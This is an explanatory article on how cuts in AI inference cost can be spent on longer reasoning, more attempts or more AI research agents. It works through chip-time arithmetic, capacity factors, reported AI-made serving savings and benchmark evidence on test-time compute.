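# How cheaper inference turns into longer reasoning, more attempts and more AI researchers

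## What inference costs and what a saving can be spent on

Inference means running a trained AI model to produce output. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word on average, and processing each token occupies specialised chips for a small fraction of a second. When engineers shorten that time, the same chips produce more tokens. The laboratory running them can use the extra tokens to have the model reason longer about each problem or attempt each problem more often. It can also assign more copies of the model to AI research as agents, which plan, write code and use tools for hours with little supervision.

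The agents attract the most speculation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, has described a loop they might create, in which agents working on AI speed up its progress and faster progress makes it possible to run still more agents. How much a given saving in the cost of a token contributes to this loop depends on how much results improve with longer reasoning or another attempt, how many agents a stock of chips can run, and whether more agents speed up research.

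### Why a token takes chip time

Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, making a full pass through its layers for each one. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), a paper on making long prompts cheaper, uses the usual figure of about two operations per token for each active parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Active parameters are those a model uses for a given token, and many recent models leave most of their parameters idle. A model with 31 billion active parameters therefore performs about 62 billion operations per token.

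A chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory, and in decode the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic. Operators get round this by processing many requests together as a batch, so that one fetch serves all of them. For the simplest case, a short prompt and a model that fits on one chip, Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives the cost as

chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) ÷ (b × B) and (2 × N) ÷ C

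where N is the number of parameters, p the bytes each one occupies, b the number of requests in the batch, B the bytes the chip can read per second and C the operations it can perform per second. The first term is memory time and the second is arithmetic time. Only the larger one counts, because the chip fetches and calculates simultaneously.

Google's Gemma-4-31B has 31 billion parameters, which fill 62 gigabytes at two bytes each. An Nvidia B200 chip can read at most 8 trillion bytes and perform at most 2.25 quadrillion operations per second, so it takes 7.75 milliseconds to fetch the parameters once and 0.028 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. A chip serving a single request would spend nearly all its time waiting for memory. At a batch of about 280 requests, fetching and arithmetic take equally long, and each token costs roughly 1/280 as much. A larger batch would slow every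 answer without making tokens any cheaper.

Long prompts complicate this picture. To avoid reprocessing all the earlier text at every step, the model keeps a record called the KV cache, which holds two vectors, a "key" and a "value", in each attention layer for every token it has read or written. Requests in a batch share the parameters, but each has its own cache, which the chip has to reread for every new token. In the tests reported in *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention*, Gemma-4-31B's answers averaged 337 tokens, with about 41,000 tokens of earlier text in view. The paper estimates that writing such an answer takes 276 milliseconds of chip time, 23 for arithmetic and 253 for reading the cache. These figures are calculated from the chip's peak rates and assumed efficiencies, so the true times will differ somewhat, but reading the cache would still take most of the time even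 if the estimates were off by a good deal.

The cache also takes up memory. *PipeMax* (2026) gives the example of Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size, which needs about 133 gigabytes of cache for 512 requests of only 1,024 tokens each. At the prompt lengths of the Gemma tests, a single B200 with 192 gigabytes of memory would have room for the parameters and only about 30 requests, while tokens are cheapest at 280 requests. Operators therefore spread a model over many chips, and designers reduce the amount of cache the chips must reread. Among models in use in August 2026, that amount ranged from about 254,000 bytes per token of earlier text in MiniMax-M2.7 to 352 bytes in GLM-5.3-Flash.

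Batch size also affects how fast each copy of a model runs. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, considers a hypothetical stock of 1,000 future inference chips running a model with 10 trillion parameters. With large batches, the chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second each. With small batches and each instance of the model spread over ten chips, they could run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. The slower arrangement produces almost 15 times as many tokens in total, so the daily output of a stock of chips depends on how fast each copy has to run.

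Agents send the same instructions and history back to the model at every step, so operators store the cache from earlier steps and reuse it. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) describes a case in which this cut computation by 54%. A token's cost depends on whether the model rereads it from a stored cache, reads it fresh or writes it, but estimates of AI workforces mostly use one average cost for all tokens.

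### Serving cost and price

Serving cost is the chip time an operator uses to produce a token. Price is what a customer pays for that token, and a change in price doesn't reliably show how much the serving cost has changed. In July 2026 OpenAI announced in *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) that better low-level software, some of it written by the model, had lowered its serving costs by 20%. The next day, in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company kept the price of its flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same but cut the price of the smaller Terra by 20% and that of Luna, the smallest, by 80%.

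Competition and investors' money widen the gap between price and serving cost. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) put the profit margin of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at −94% in 2024 and about +40% in 2025. A −94% margin means spending $1.94 for every dollar of revenue. Prices can also reflect speed. OpenAI charges twice the standard rate for a mode that runs Sol up to 2.5 times as fast. Calculating what a laboratory can do with its own chips requires the serving cost, which outsiders rarely see.

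### From chips to AI researchers

Two formulas carry the estimate from hardware to workforce. The first is

tokens per day = chip operations per day × share of them usefully employed ÷ operations per token

Epoch AI applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. It assumed chips equal in computing power to about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100s, with 5% to 30% of their capacity doing useful work, which gave around 10²⁵ operations a day. It guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, and so needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gave 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages came to about 20 trillion. This falls within the first range, but the agreement is weak evidence because that range spans a factor of ten.

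The share usefully employed looks low because it reflects everything the formula leaves out, mainly time spent waiting for memory. In the Gemma example, the average answer needs about 21 trillion operations, and a B200 could in principle perform 620 trillion in 276 milliseconds, so the useful share is a little over 3%. Tokens per day increase if software raises this share by moving data more efficiently, or if a smaller model reduces the operations needed per token.

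The second formula is

AI researchers = tokens per day × share given to research ÷ tokens one researcher uses in a day

The formula's last term is the least certain. Epoch AI got about 240,000 tokens per eight-hour day by matching tokens to the speed of human thought, but 800,000 to 8 million from GPT-5's token use on software tasks that take people a known time. The highest figure is more than thirty times the lowest, so this assumption can change the estimated number of researchers far more than a 20% saving does. The formula also estimates only how many agents the chips can keep running, and doesn't account for how good they are at research.

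### A running example

The following numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. A laboratory's chips generate 1 trillion tokens a day, all used for research. One researcher-day of work takes 4 million tokens, split across four independent attempts at a problem that use 1 million tokens each. The laboratory therefore gets 250,000 researcher-days of work per calendar day.

Now serving cost falls by 20%. Each token needs 0.8 of the chip time it needed before, so the same chips produce 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many, or 1.25 trillion. This multiplier is the capacity factor, and for a cost cut of s it equals 1 ÷ (1 − s). It grows faster than the cut does: halving the cost doubles output, and an 80% cut multiplies it by five. The laboratory could spend its extra 250 billion tokens in any of these ways:

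| | Attempts per researcher-day | Tokens per attempt | Researcher-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the saving | 4 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| Longer reasoning | 4 | 1.25 million | 250,000 |
| More attempts | 5 | 1 million | 250,000 |
| More researchers | 4 | 1 million | 312,500 |

The numbers in each of the last three rows multiply to 1.25 trillion. A laboratory can split the saving among the three uses, but it cannot have 25% more of each. All three are forms of test-time compute, which is computation used when a model works on a problem rather than when it trains. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), also distinguishes between one long run, which gives an agent space to explore and fix its mistakes, and several shorter runs, which raise the chance that at least one succeeds.

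The example treats every token as equally expensive, which makes longer reasoning look cheaper than it is. The chip has to reread a larger cache to generate a token late in a long attempt than to generate an early one. In the extreme case, where rereading the cache is the whole cost and the model keeps all earlier text in view, the cost of an attempt rises with the square of its length. An attempt 25% longer would then cost 56% more, and the 20% saving would pay for attempts only about 12% longer. The simple arithmetic is more accurate for models with small caches and for agents that discard or summarise old material. Extra attempts mostly avoid this problem, since each starts again from the short prompt and can reuse the stored cache for it.

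### Other claims on the same chips

No real laboratory gives all its tokens to research. Customers want them, and in July 2026 OpenAI described demand for its models as growing faster than capacity. By the estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company divided its 2025 computing roughly evenly between serving products and research and development, a category that includes training. Dean sketched a finer division for a leading company in 2026, which he called a best guess:

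| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% |
| Serving customers | 28% |
| Generating training data | 20% |
| Research experiments | 6% |
| Running AI systems that help with research | 4% |
| Monitoring | 2% |

If that is even roughly right, a saving across all inference frees far more chip time in customer service than in the small share used to run AI researchers. How many more AI researchers run depends on whether managers move any of the time freed in customer service to research.

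The laboratory in the example could also keep producing 1 trillion tokens a day and use the freed fifth of its hardware to train a new model or run experiments that test research ideas. It may need those experiments more than it needs additional AI researchers.

Lowering prices uses up the freed capacity less directly. If customers bought the same number of tokens for less money, the laboratory would lose revenue and keep its spare capacity. In practice, they tend to buy more. Axios reported in March 2026 that usage was surging as prices fell, and that companies' total spending on AI was rising too. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, OpenAI's finance chief, Friar (2026), welcomed this as an instance of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency makes so many new uses worthwhile that total consumption grows. The new usage then occupies the chips that the saving freed, though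 the income from it can pay for more chips later.

Until those chips arrive, the supply is fixed, so giving more computing power to one use leaves less for others. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in Tae Kim's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the most intense conversations inside the company are about who gets computing power. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run the laboratories' models for their own customers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* cautions that a laboratory may not have enough control over those chips to use them for research.

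## Measuring the saving, including savings made by AI

Laboratories report some efficiency gains as lower costs and others as higher output, and the same percentage implies a different capacity gain in each case. A rise of g in output per chip gives a capacity factor of 1 + g, so a 20% rise gives 1.20, while a 20% cut in cost gives 1.25. Finding out what a reported percentage refers to is harder, since many published gains apply to only one step in serving a model.

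### OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6

In September, *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to reduce OpenAI's end-to-end serving costs by 20%, and that additional improvements had raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. A 20% cut in cost gives a capacity factor of 1.25, and a 15% rise in output gives 1.15. If the gains are separate and each applies to the whole cost of serving, they multiply to about 1.44, so chips that used to produce 1 trillion tokens a day would produce about 1.44 trillion.

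According to the engineering post that OpenAI published in July, the 20% came from work on kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. Sol found calculations that the chips could do in advance, skip or run side by side, and rewrote the kernels OpenAI was using. The 15% came from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass. When the main model accepts several guesses, it produces several tokens, instead of one, for each round of fetching the parameters and rereading the cache. Sol ran hundreds of experiments on the size, structure and features of its own draft model, then launched the training of the improved version and dealt with hardware failures and instability during training.

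The two gains don't appear to overlap, but they may not multiply in full. OpenAI described the kernel saving as end-to-end, meaning a share of the whole serving cost, whereas the 15% gain is for token generation, which may leave out prefill. If generation and prefill each took half of the chip time, a 15% gain in generation would raise total output by 7%, and the combined factor would be 1.34. OpenAI has not published a combined figure. The 1.25 for the kernel saving alone is firmer than the combined 1.44, which assumes that the 15% gain applies to all of serving.

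Both are self-reported, and OpenAI did not state what mix of requests it measured or which version of its software it compared against. The total saving could also be larger than 1.44. According to the same post, better load balancing "dramatically" reduced costs by spreading requests so that some chips don't sit idle while others have a queue, and Sol also tuned the serving software for different kinds of request. OpenAI did not state how much either change saved.

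### Other savings made by AI

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports an earlier gain. OpenAI's serving software used to divide the requests on each chip into a fixed number of chunks to balance the work among the chip's computing cores, but no fixed number suits every mixture of long and short requests. Codex, the company's coding agent, analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote rules that adapt the division to the requests. These rules increased token-generation speed by more than 20%.

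If total output rose as much as speed, the capacity factor was 1.20. The purpose was to keep more of the chip busy, not to gain speed and lose output by using smaller batches, so total output probably rose too, though perhaps by a different amount. If the July measurements started from software that already contained these rules, and all three gains covered the whole cost of serving, the gains would multiply to about 1.7. That would be a large saving for a few months' work, but it depends on interpreting the evidence generously at every step.

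Google has a longer record of this kind of work. Google DeepMind (2025) reported results from AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini models write variants of a program, automatic tests score them, and the best variants become the starting point for more. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini, which made the kernel that performs them 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a kernel for the step in which a model consults earlier text, by up to 32.5%. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes a simple rule AlphaEvolve found for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide.

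None of these is a serving-cost figure for a language model. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, doesn't give one either. By then Google was regularly using the system to help design TPUs, its own AI chips. AlphaEvolve had also found better rules for deciding which data to discard from a cache in two days, a job that had previously taken people months. The update also mentions a roughly fourfold speed-up in training and running a set of models for Schrödinger, a software company, but those models simulate molecules.

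| Work done with AI | Reported gain | Capacity factor for serving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 kernels | 20% lower end-to-end serving cost | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.6 draft model | Over 15% more efficient token generation | About 1.15 if generation is the whole cost, 1.07 if it is half |
| GPT-5.5 load balancing | Over 20% faster token generation | About 1.20 if total output rose equally |
| AlphaEvolve job scheduling | 0.7% of Google's computing recovered | About 1.007 if serving gained its proportional share |
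| AlphaEvolve matrix kernel | 23% faster kernel, 1% less training time | Unknown, since Google measured training |

### From one kernel to the whole system

The gap between AlphaEvolve's 23% and its 1% has a simple cause. A faster kernel saves time only while that kernel is running, and the rest of the work takes as long as before. Suppose engineers double the speed of kernels that account for 60% of the chip time needed to serve a model. The other 40% stays the same and the 60% shrinks to 30%, so the job takes 70% of its former time and the capacity factor is

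1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.3) = 1.43

instead of 2. In general, speeding up a fraction f of the work by a factor of k gives 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k). Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Even infinitely fast kernels would get the laboratory in this example no further than 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, because the untouched 40% would remain.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly what share of training time Google's kernel took up. For a 23% speed-up to reduce training time by 1%, that share must have been about 5%. The 32.5% speed-up for FlashAttention also has to be scaled by the kernel's share of chip time. If that kernel took a fifth of the chip time in serving some model, the whole system would produce about 5% more tokens. The reported speed-up was "up to" 32.5%, which suggests that this was the best case.

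OpenAI's 20% needs no such correction because the company measured it end to end. Many other announcements cover only a single kernel, and nobody can convert them into capacity factors without knowing that kernel's share of the running time.

### Price cuts

Estimating savings from prices leads to larger mistakes. OpenAI had just reported cutting Sol's serving cost by 20% when it changed its prices in July. Treating those price changes as cost cuts would give capacity factors of 1.25 for Terra, 5 for Luna and 1, meaning no saving, for Sol.

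Sol's price later fell by 20% for input and 33% for output. A 33% cut in cost would mean a capacity factor of about 1.5. But according to *GPT-5.6 Sol*, the model's page for developers, the new prices are promotional and OpenAI promises them only until 21 November 2026, whereas a saving in chip time doesn't expire. Prices can also rise when serving cost doesn't: OpenAI charged more per token for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, although the two models generated tokens equally fast in use.

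Cost per task is even less suitable for the calculation. OpenAI put Luna's at roughly 6% of that of comparable models a year earlier, an apparent saving of almost 17 times. That figure depends on both the prices customers pay and the number of tokens each model uses to finish a task. Using fewer tokens per task would be a real saving for a laboratory running AI researchers, but it belongs in the estimate of how many tokens a researcher uses in a day. Including it in the capacity factor as well would count it twice.

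### Short chats and long-running agents

A capacity factor also depends on the requests it was measured on. In the long-prompt Gemma example, arithmetic took only 23 of the 276 milliseconds per answer, and reading the KV cache took the rest. Halving the arithmetic time would give a factor of 1.04, while halving the cache-reading time would give 1.85. For a short chat, with hardly any cache to read, halving the arithmetic time would give the larger factor.

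An AI researcher that has been reading code and test results for an hour is much more like the Gemma example than like a short chat. OpenAI's 20% figure may therefore be too high or too low for such an agent. Agents with long histories gain less than average if the new kernels mainly reduce arithmetic, but may gain more if the kernels mainly reduce data movement. OpenAI noted that the best configuration for its serving software depends heavily on prompt and answer length, batch size and how much of the prompt is already cached.

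Averages can also hide losses at particular lengths. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes an entry to a kernel-writing contest whose main target was average latency across a set of input sizes. The team had to check separately for sizes where a new kernel was slower than the old one, and for unusual cases that needed their own kernels.

Speculative decoding is especially useful with long histories because the model can generate several tokens from one reading of the cache. The 15% gain from Sol's better draft model might therefore help an agent more than someone asking a quick question, if the draft model predicts tokens as accurately in the middle of a long task.

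The software around the model can keep the history short, so that the chip has less to reread at every later step. OpenAI's agents load many tool descriptions only when needed, and the software cuts off each tool's output at 10,000 tokens unless the model requests more. Kernel benchmarks would not measure this saving, and a chat service would hardly benefit from it.

### How much of the work AI does alone

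OpenAI's July engineering post described Sol as rewriting kernels "autonomously". The next day's price announcement said this happened within a human-led process, and that the kernel work "helped" reduce costs by 20%. Both descriptions can be true if people decide what to improve and how to test it, while the model searches for the improvement.

In the kernel contest, for example, people set the objective, built the system for testing kernels on B200 chips and decided what counted as an acceptable result. When progress stalled, they switched between GPT and Claude models or had several agents debate the problem. The agents wrote candidate kernels, often trying several different approaches at once, read the measurements and proposed what to try next. A candidate passed only if it compiled, gave correct answers and met the speed target. OpenAI has also invested in tools for checking that the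 kernels Sol writes are correct.

Agents working alone still fail at most of the tasks researchers give them on serving software as a whole. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an internal study published in November, put their autonomous success rate at 25% for writing inference and serving code, the lowest figure in its headline breakdown. The rates were 35% for launching training runs and 79% for monitoring them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 43% for building research infrastructure, a broader category, and notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

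Between March and October, the success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. Better agents may not account for the whole rise, because researchers also changed what they delegated as they used agents more. An earlier study with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), explains that an AI classifier judged whether tasks had succeeded and that the company left out those with uncertain outcomes. It also found that people had stepped in to help at least once in more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that were counted as successful.

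Agents that fail three times out of four can still contribute to a 20% saving because kernel writing suits them unusually well. A test can show within minutes whether a new kernel is correct and faster, so failed attempts waste little time, and one success can go onto every chip that runs the model. Much other serving code has to work with systems whose faults appear only under real traffic. The 25% success rate covers all the serving code researchers delegated, and it does not mean that AI was responsible for a quarter of the saving.

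A better measure of AI's contribution would be the difference between OpenAI's actual serving cost and the cost its engineers would have achieved without Sol. OpenAI hasn't published this comparison. Google DeepMind's experience suggests that part of the benefit is faster development, since AlphaEvolve reduced kernel optimisation from weeks of expert work to days of automated experiments. If so, some of the same savings would have come without AI, but later.

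Agents also do maintenance that adds nothing to the capacity factor. *How OpenAI's Performance Factory keeps ChatGPT fast* (2026) describes a system that starts an agent whenever ChatGPT slows down. In a little over three months, the system tracked more than 1,700 investigations and found the cause in over 600, with engineers reviewing the proposed repairs. This work may well be valuable, but it restores speed that the service had lost, so counting each repair as a new saving would overstate how much AI has improved the software.

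### How far savings can go

Software can't make a chip exceed its maximum speed, which limits the total saving available for one unchanged model on the same hardware. Epoch AI gives a range of 5% to 30% for the share of computing capacity put to useful work, based partly on its own estimates for two openly available models, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-R1. At 30%, perfect software would raise output by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.3. At 5%, the factor would be 20.

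Five successive cost cuts of 20% multiply the output from the same budget by 3.05, which would use up nearly all the room for improvement in the more efficient case. The less efficient case would have room for thirteen such cuts. AI that repeatedly made its own inference cheaper would reach this limit unless the model or the hardware also changed.

Waiting for memory lowers the practical limit on speedup. In the Gemma example, eliminating the arithmetic altogether would speed up inference by a factor of only 1.09, not the roughly 30 suggested by the useful share of a little over 3%, because the time spent reading the cache would remain. Larger batches wouldn't shorten that time, and better kernels could shorten it only until the chip was reading memory at its maximum rate.

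Speculative decoding partly avoids this limit by reading the cache less often. If the main model wrote two tokens per pass on average, the time spent on the cache would halve and the factor would approach 1.85, falling somewhat short because the small draft model and its rejected guesses also use chip time. Further gains would depend on how many tokens in a row the draft model can guess correctly, which varies with the text. Epoch AI acknowledged that memory bandwidth, the rate at which chips can read from memory, usually limits generation with long contexts, and that a more sophisticated estimate could model a laboratory's total bandwidth directly.

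The laboratory can save more by changing the model. Halving the number of active parameters halves the arithmetic per token, and storing each parameter in one byte instead of two halves the parameter data that the chip has to fetch. Neither change shrinks the KV cache by itself, so designers who want a smaller cache also have to alter the model's attention layers or store the cache in fewer bytes.

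Gains from smaller models and lower precision are different because the tokens may be worse. A smaller model may need more attempts to solve a problem, or fail to solve it at all, and lower precision introduces rounding errors that can affect the answers. A laboratory that doubled its output this way would have to test the new model on research tasks before claiming it had twice as many AI researchers. Gains from lower precision could also be counted twice, because Epoch AI's estimate already assumes that chips run models with four-bit numbers where the hardware allows it and eight-bit numbers elsewhere. A laboratory's move to four bits may therefore already be included in the starting figure.

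New hardware changes the chips that run a model without changing the model itself. OpenAI tested Jalapeño, its first custom inference chip, on three publicly available models. At peak, it produced 1.5 to 1.9 times as many tokens per watt as the commercial systems in the comparison, based on the chips' rated power. OpenAI planned to start installing Jalapeño by the end of 2026. The figure indicates how much more a data centre with a fixed electricity supply might produce after replacing its chips, but not how much its existing chips can produce.

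## Longer reasoning or more attempts at one problem

With a capacity factor of 1.25, a laboratory can use a quarter more tokens on every problem with the same chips. The model can use the extra tokens to continue one attempt or to start another from the beginning. How much this helps depends heavily on the kind of problem, but the gain from only a quarter more tokens is usually small.

### What longer reasoning buys

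A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. Given more tokens, it can try a second method, check a calculation or return to a step that looks wrong. An agent can also run its code, read the errors and fix them. When the record of a run grows too long for the model, the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary so the run can continue. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that a model working this way can recover from an early misunderstanding of the problem only by correcting itself, because it has no other attempt to fall back on.

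On many sets of test tasks, the score rises by roughly the same amount each time the token budget grows tenfold. A likely reason is that tasks differ enormously in how much work they need. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take, so each larger budget brings another slice of tasks within reach. Suppose that 20 tasks out of 100 need between 100,000 and 1 million tokens, another 20 need between 1 million and 10 million, and both groups are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase then adds 20 points to the score. A factor of 1.25 covers only a small part of a tenfold step, since

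log₁₀(1.25) = 0.097

so it adds about 2 points. Doubling the budget would add 6.

The most careful measurements are in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), which tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models released between May 2025 and March 2026. It used five sets of tasks: FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects), HealthBench (medical conversations, graded by a model against doctors' criteria), TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software). Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, and the model could submit up to 999 answers. The model was shown whether each answer was correct in half the runs, and only that the answer had been saved in the rest.

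The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the usual published level to the level used in the study. The last column estimates the gain from raising the budget by a factor of 1.25, assuming that the score rose linearly with the logarithm of the budget.

| Tasks | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | Gain from 1.25 times the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 1.1 |
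| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 0.6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.01 |

These numbers are rough. The FrontierMath test had only 12 problems, and its gain is uncertain by 11 points either way. The TerminalBench estimate extrapolates a rate from a short part of the curve. Still, none of the five suggests that a 20% cut in serving cost would raise scores by much more than a point through longer reasoning alone.

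The gains on software look small partly because evaluators already use large budgets there. AISI's summary of this research, which starts from a lower budget, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software sets by about 25%. A laboratory that gives its agents 1 million tokens per task would therefore gain more from cheaper inference than one that already gives them 16 million. Performance on hacking tasks improves with even larger budgets. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's main cybersecurity set were solved only with 10 million tokens or more, and all ten models tested on that set were still improving at 50 million.

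McFadyen and colleagues scored their runs in a way that prevents the curves from falling. On most of the task sets, a run counted as successful once the model submitted a correct answer, even if it later replaced that answer with a wrong one. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission in the runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most task sets. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. There was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers.

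### Where longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Longer reasoning can make a model's final answers less accurate. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three small models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, trained to imitate the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Whenever a model was about to stop reasoning, the researchers inserted "Wait" to make it continue. On school arithmetic problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. By then, repeated sampling from the same reasoning also gave a much wider spread of answers.

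A laboratory would have little reason to force a small model to continue after it has finished. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) used tasks designed to expose particular weaknesses in nine larger or more capable models: Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, OpenAI's o3-mini, o4-mini and o3, and the openly available Qwen3-32B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek R1. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant statements about probability and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it barely reasoned, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more reasoning, Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Showing it a few students with their actual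 grades largely corrected this.

Some of the steepest declines came from comparing long and short answers that a model gave under the same instructions. In one such comparison, with five distracting statements in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% as its answers got longer. But a model may write more because it is already struggling with the problem, in which case the extra length did not cause the error. When the researchers set the reasoning budget themselves, R1's accuracy did not collapse, though Opus 4's still declined. On standard arithmetic tests, none of the models became less accurate with longer reasoning, so the harm depends on features the researchers built into their tasks.

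These models are now more than a year old, but more recent research has found similar problems in agents. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues in which higher reasoning effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 combinations of model, agent software and test. In their own experiments, Yang, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash review its progress after every two steps while it carried out tasks across several apps. The reviews raised the average cost by half and reduced the number of tasks completed from 78 to 55 out of 160.

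A short calculation shows how checking one's own work can lower a score. Let p be the share of first answers that are correct, r the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and d the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

(1 − p) × r − p × d

which is positive only when p is below r ÷ (r + d). If revision repairs 10% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of correct ones, it helps a model that starts below 67% accuracy and harms one that starts above it. At 80%, the model gains 2 points from repairs and loses 4 from spoiled answers. Better models therefore need to be more careful about changing their minds, or to stop once a test confirms that the answer is correct.

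### More attempts

Starting again avoids carrying an early mistake through the whole run. If a model solves a problem with probability p each time it tries, it fails once with probability 1 − p and fails k separate attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is called coverage, or pass@k:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.3, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, and with five attempts it is 83%. The laboratory in the running example already makes four attempts at each problem, so it would gain 7 points by spending its 20% saving on a fifth. That looks much better than longer reasoning, which gained a point or less on the benchmarks.

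Coverage on a whole set of problems rises more slowly, because p varies from problem to problem. Suppose the model solves half the problems with probability 0.6 and has no chance on the others. Its average success rate is still 30%, but four attempts now give coverage of 48.7%, and a fifth raises it only to 49.5% because the model has already solved nearly every problem it can. Recurring errors have the same effect. If a misconception learned in training causes the model to fail a problem, each new attempt is likely to fail in the same way.

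In experiments by Yang and colleagues, models given three attempts solved fewer problems than the simple formula predicts. Qwen3-Next, an openly available model, solved 31 of 60 mathematics problems in one attempt. If its chance of success had been the same on every problem, it would have solved about 53 within three attempts, but it solved 38. GLM-5 solved 66 of 100 programming problems in one attempt and 88 within three, where the formula predicts 96.

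Models can also repeat themselves within a single run. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run when the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. On SWE-Bench Pro, when models were told whether each answer was correct, 69% of runs succeeded, 31% ended in this kind of repetition and only 0.3% ran out of tokens. Nearly all the failed runs therefore stopped because the model was repeating an answer, with tokens still available. A fresh run might have produced something different, but allowing more tokens in the same run would probably not have helped.

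*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown and colleagues, 2024), an early study of repeated attempts, found that gains continued over large numbers of attempts. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) describes it as showing that the logarithm of coverage follows a power law in the number of attempts. A varied set of problems can produce such a curve, because the model solves the easy ones in the first few attempts, while those it solves once in a hundred or a thousand tries keep adding successes long afterwards. For these hard problems, coverage at first grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. At p = 0.01, going from four attempts to five uses 25% more tokens and raises coverage from 3.9% to 4.9%, a relative increase of almost 25%.

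### Finding the correct attempt

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any of the attempts is correct, but a laboratory still has to pick out the correct one. If each attempt has a probability p = 0.3 of being correct, a laboratory that chooses one at random will be right 30% of the time, however many attempts it makes. In *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, a review of research on where to spend computing power, Emadi (2026) warns that studies often report coverage even though the user of a real system receives one answer. They may also leave out the cost of the checker, the test or model that tells correct attempts from wrong ones.

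With a reliable automatic checker, the laboratory can stop as soon as one attempt passes, so allowing a fifth attempt takes fewer extra tokens than it first appears. With p = 0.3 and a limit of four, it makes 2.5 attempts on average. A quarter more tokens would let it raise the limit to eight rather than five, and coverage would reach 94%. The gain is smaller when the model can't solve some of the problems, since those use up every attempt allowed. In the example where the model has no chance on half the problems, the same increase in tokens would raise the limit only to five.

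Many checkers make mistakes, and these do more damage as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a test passes every correct answer and also 10% of wrong ones, and the laboratory accepts the first answer that passes. At p = 0.3, four attempts lead to a correct final answer 68% of the time and five attempts 73%. More attempts can't raise this above 81%, because a wrong answer sometimes passes before a correct one does. On a hard problem with p = 0.01, more than nine in ten of the answers that pass are wrong. Hariri and colleagues describe a related danger with models trained to score answers, where having more candidates increases the chance that one contains an error the scoring model rewards.

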